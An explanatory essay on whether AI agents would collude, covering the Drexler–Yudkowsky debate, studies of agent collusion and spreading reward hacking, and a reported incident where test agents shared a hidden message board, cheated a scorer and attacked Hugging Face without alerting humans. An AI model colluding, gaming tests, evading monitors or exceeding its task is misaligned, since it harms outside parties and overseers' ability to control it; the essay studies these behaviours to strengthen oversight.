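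Drexler thinks the harder settings are practical and often useful for other reasons. A company that wants a good plan can ask several different systems for proposals and have others look for flaws, and a single honest critic may be enough to expose a deception. The company can also give each system only the information its task requires and have it treat every problem as new. This is reasonable for systems that one developer controls, but it is harder to apply to A, B and C, which may belong to different companies and meet D on an open network.

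### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be arrogant to expect a human design to stop them. Each could model the others and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return, possibly without exchanging any messages.

How easily misaligned agents could collude depends on how alike they are. Suppose each of the 20 gains 10 if all of them collude, while one that tries to collude and fails loses 90 because people retire it. Each should then try only if it thinks the chance that the other 19 will all join is above 90 per cent. If the others decide independently, each must be about 99.4 per cent likely to join. But if all 20 are copies that reason in the same way, each can expect the rest to do whatever it does.

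The reply also assumes that the systems have goals that collusion would advance. Drexler doubts that intelligence implies such goals. A model trained to predict text can imitate an agent with goals without having any itself, and a system that keeps no memory between questions would gain little from long-term collusion. This argument is stronger for question-answering systems than for agents trained to pursue a task for days.

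Another premise is that the systems can work out what kind of minds they are dealing with. Drexler would withhold the information they need, but Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to infer it anyway. Greater intelligence makes collusion easier to plan, but a system that correctly infers the existence of rivals, auditors and critics with opposing goals might also conclude that a conspiracy would fail.

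Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about the burden of proof. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AIs would not collude, so he doesn't see groups that would, such as identical copies, as counterexamples. Yudkowsky accepts that a non-colluding set of superintelligences could exist, but doubts that developers could find one using present training methods, which produce systems nobody can interpret. Drexler's claim can be true but of little use to a developer who can't tell whether a particular set of AIs would collude.

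Yudkowsky is more willing to believe that fairly weak AIs could fail to collude, but he asks how they could stop a much stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use the weak AIs to design and build defences before then, while the defenders still control most physical resources. Yudkowsky would rather build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, because AIs that spy on one another must become good at thinking about deception. The same objection applies to A, B and C, because they can't contain D without thinking hard about how it might deceive them.

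### Whom misaligned agents would side with

Misaligned agents probably don't share one another's goals, but people may still be unable to play them off against each other. A common argument for this compares people to a tribe visited by two rival colonial powers. The tribe's leader offers each power help against the other, but the powers understand each other better and meet far more often, so they discover the scheme and divide the land between them. AIs could likewise bargain with one another much faster than with people. They might even agree to build a successor that gives some weight to each of their goals, and check its design before handing over their resources. People who couldn't check the design couldn't safely join the agreement.

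The historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because the strong did not always unite against the weak. Colonial powers fought one another for territory, and some of the peoples they met did better than their neighbours by choosing the right ally. Even so, choosing well seldom left a people better off than before colonisation.

A more hopeful argument is that partly aligned AIs would cooperate around human interests because they share them. Suppose ten agents each give 30 per cent of their concern to human interests and 70 per cent to a different private goal. A compromise that weights the agents equally would give human interests 30 per cent and each private goal 7 per cent. Agents with purely private goals would have no such shared interest, and their alliance might break up after it won, as the alliance between the Soviet Union and the Western powers did after 1945.

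Human interests come first in this compromise only if the private goals differ. If all ten agents come from similar training and share one unintended goal, that goal gets 70 per cent. Different private goals could also prevail if they all require taking resources from people.

### Secret channels in cooperative teams

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary language models collude when they get the chance. Teams of agents worked on shared tasks such as arranging hospital transfers, assigning software jobs and scheduling meetings. The researchers gave two team members a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public one. They told some pairs to maximise their own joint reward and gave other pairs no extra instructions.

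The researchers measured the agents' actions and words separately. A pair had an advantage if its members came closer than their teammates did to the best results they could have got by changing their own choices. A language model also rated the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

| Change after adding a private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise their own reward |
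|---|---|---|
| Models whose pairs gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose conversation score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues call the behaviour in the first column "unprompted collusion". The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the channel made no difference, each model would be about equally likely to show a rise or a fall, and 11 or more of the 19 would show a rise about one time in three. The researchers also note that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra way to communicate, which might help even honest agents coordinate better.

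The evidence that agents will collude when told to is much stronger. However, some agents planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore flag some harmless agents and miss some harmful ones.

An agent's position could matter more than the number of its allies. In the hospital task, one agent controlled the supplies that every department needed. When colluders tried to harm the whole system, coalitions that included this agent raised the team's shortfall from 0.04–0.09 to 0.16–0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions of departments did less damage, and those running Kimi-K2 did almost none. The power totals in the running example don't account for position, but a weak agent that controls D's electricity could be worth more to a coalition than a strong one that doesn't.

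A misaligned coalition also has to divide up tasks, and colluders sometimes interfered with one another. Some tried to influence teammates by claiming authority or trading favours. In the worst cases, this led them all to pursue the same task and made their own shortfall more than two and a half times as large.

Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion. Neither countermeasure would stop A, B and C from cooperating in front of the people they serve.

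### How cheating spreads without an agreement

Agents can also drift into misconduct together without any of them proposing it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. They could also cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which their instructions forbade.

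When working alone, 7 per cent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw cheating marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The 94 per cent figure doesn't apply to AI agents in general. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

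Catching cheats didn't stop them from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. The record showed them a method that worked as well as what their teammates had got away with. A coalition that publishes exactly how D broke the rules may therefore teach some of its own members to do the same.

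Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted". One planted agent in each network cheated every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Across the rounds, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

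This is imitation rather than collusion, so not all of Drexler's conditions would prevent it. Making a conspiracy depend on every member wouldn't stop agents that copy one another without conspiring. Limiting what the agents see of one another's work would help, and so would including models that don't copy.

### The message-board incident

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a program. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had shared an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and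 data.

Most of the agents that joined the attack on another company wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject those answers, and they wanted to get around that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never set one up.

The group met several of the conditions for a strong coalition. About 95 per cent of its members were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They could communicate freely, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all, so they did not have to divide the gains. When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them took part.

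METR noticed no free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. One agent with a large remaining budget concluded that its "sacrifice" was "rational" after others pressed it to go ahead. But many of these volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway and that they had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher said that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases.

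Within days, the agents had developed their own versions of many of the tools that A, B and C would need. They assigned work, put actions on hold and let one another veto plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking signatures. They didn't always use these tools well. One agent waited only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead, and another seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

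Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to data, which it considered social engineering, and that agent complied. The group could therefore restrain its members, but it did not use this ability to stop the break-in.

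No agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so is about six in a million. Either the agents were very unlikely to report, or their decisions weren't independent, and probably both were true. Having many members makes a conspiracy fragile only if they differ enough for one of them to report it.

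The group had few of the differences in goals and roles that Drexler recommends, so this doesn't refute him, but it does show how hard his restrictions can be to maintain. OpenAI had already erased an earlier message board on 6 July by replacing the software that agents were using to communicate. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again.

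METR's account has its own limits. The investigators had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

### Advantages that only aligned agents have

Aligned agents can discuss their plans in front of people, while colluders have to hide theirs. In principle this gives aligned agents a large advantage, because the auditing that reduced collusion in the study by Nakamura and colleagues would leave an honest coalition intact. But they have this advantage only if people are monitoring the agents. The message board ran on OpenAI's own systems, and its users made little effort to hide what they were doing from people.

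Open communication also lets honest agents warn one another, and Vaid's results suggest that these warnings influence agents more than encouragement to cheat does. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat. When the cheater endorsed it in the team chat, 53 did. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule against cheating, 18 did. In the large networks, cheating was at 12 per cent after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings and 30 per cent when they stayed silent.

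Warnings were much less effective once the system had rewarded the offence. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the record marked as accepted. A warning from an honest agent also made almost no difference when it appeared in the work record instead of the chat. A should therefore warn B and C directly and early, before D has visibly benefited from the theft.

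Another supposed advantage of aligned agents, their shared objective, is unreliable because misaligned agents don't always compete for what they gain. In the message-board incident, the agents had separate tasks but wanted the same kind of success, and one agent's success took nothing from another. The theory of bribery and expulsion applies better to misaligned agents that compete for hardware or control. A group of misaligned agents that want something they can all have at once may hold together as well as A, B and C do.

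Human backing is the clearest advantage, because people still control most of the machines, networks and accounts that agents need, and can cut off access without persuading the agents to stop. If the company hosting D cut off half of D's hardware, D's power might fall from 10 to about 5, and any two aligned agents could then beat it. The attack on Hugging Face faded after a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, stopped running at about the same moment on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know why. The next day, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

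But people can back the wrong side. If D persuades C's host that C is the defector, the coalition loses a member it needs. Human support helps aligned agents only as far as people can tell which agents are aligned, and D may supply some of the evidence they use to decide.

### Who may authorise a coalition and who can stop it

In Drexler's design for using advanced AI, people make the main decision. Competing AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised agents carry out the steps, and separate systems monitor the work and report back. If this design were applied to containment, A, B and C could present evidence against D and suggest a response, but could not decide on their own to carry it out.

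Each principal can authorize its agent to refuse to deal with D or to block D from the principal's own systems, but not to break into somebody else's computers. Shutting D down would therefore normally be a job for D's operator, or for a public authority with power over the operator. If either acts promptly, the coalition may never have to fight D.

If the operator can't or won't act, the coalition's principals need a rule for deciding jointly. Suppose each has an 80 per cent chance of approving action against a real defector within an hour, and a 10 per cent chance of approving action against an innocent agent. The table shows what happens if they judge independently and all accept the result.

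| Approvals needed from three principals | Action against a real defector approved in time | Action against an innocent agent approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 27% |
| Two | 90% | 2.8% |
| Three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from two of the three principals seems the best compromise, though its advantage shrinks if all three rely on the same false evidence. If D could win within the hour, even one approval may come too late. For such cases, the principals could authorise mild, reversible measures in advance and reserve the decision on any permanent shutdown for themselves.

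They also need a way to stop the coalition after it has started. In the example, A, B and C could control all 22 units of power after a victory, and nothing in their agreement would force them to give any back. Hammond and colleagues' possible remedies for the dangers of commitment include keeping humans in the loop and limiting agents' ability to commit themselves. Limiting that ability conflicts with the pledges that make a threat against D believable.

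One compromise is to make the coalition's authority expire. The principals could issue passwords that work for an hour and renew them only while they still approve. D would then try to cut the agents off from their principals so that the passwords lapsed. D would gain less from this if the restrictions already placed on it stayed in force when contact was lost, while the agents lost the power to take new action. For example, D would remain locked out of the shared cluster, but A, B and C couldn't seize more hardware until they heard from a person again.

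The agents must answer to the people who have the power to stop them. On the message board, agents asked one another for permission and took the lack of a veto as approval. One agent found a private key in a log and called on the other agents, rather than any human, to contain the problem. An aligned coalition could start doing the same during a long emergency, when its members reply in seconds and its principals take hours. Developers could test for this by having the group approve an action that a principal has forbidden, then checking whether the agents obey the group or the principal.
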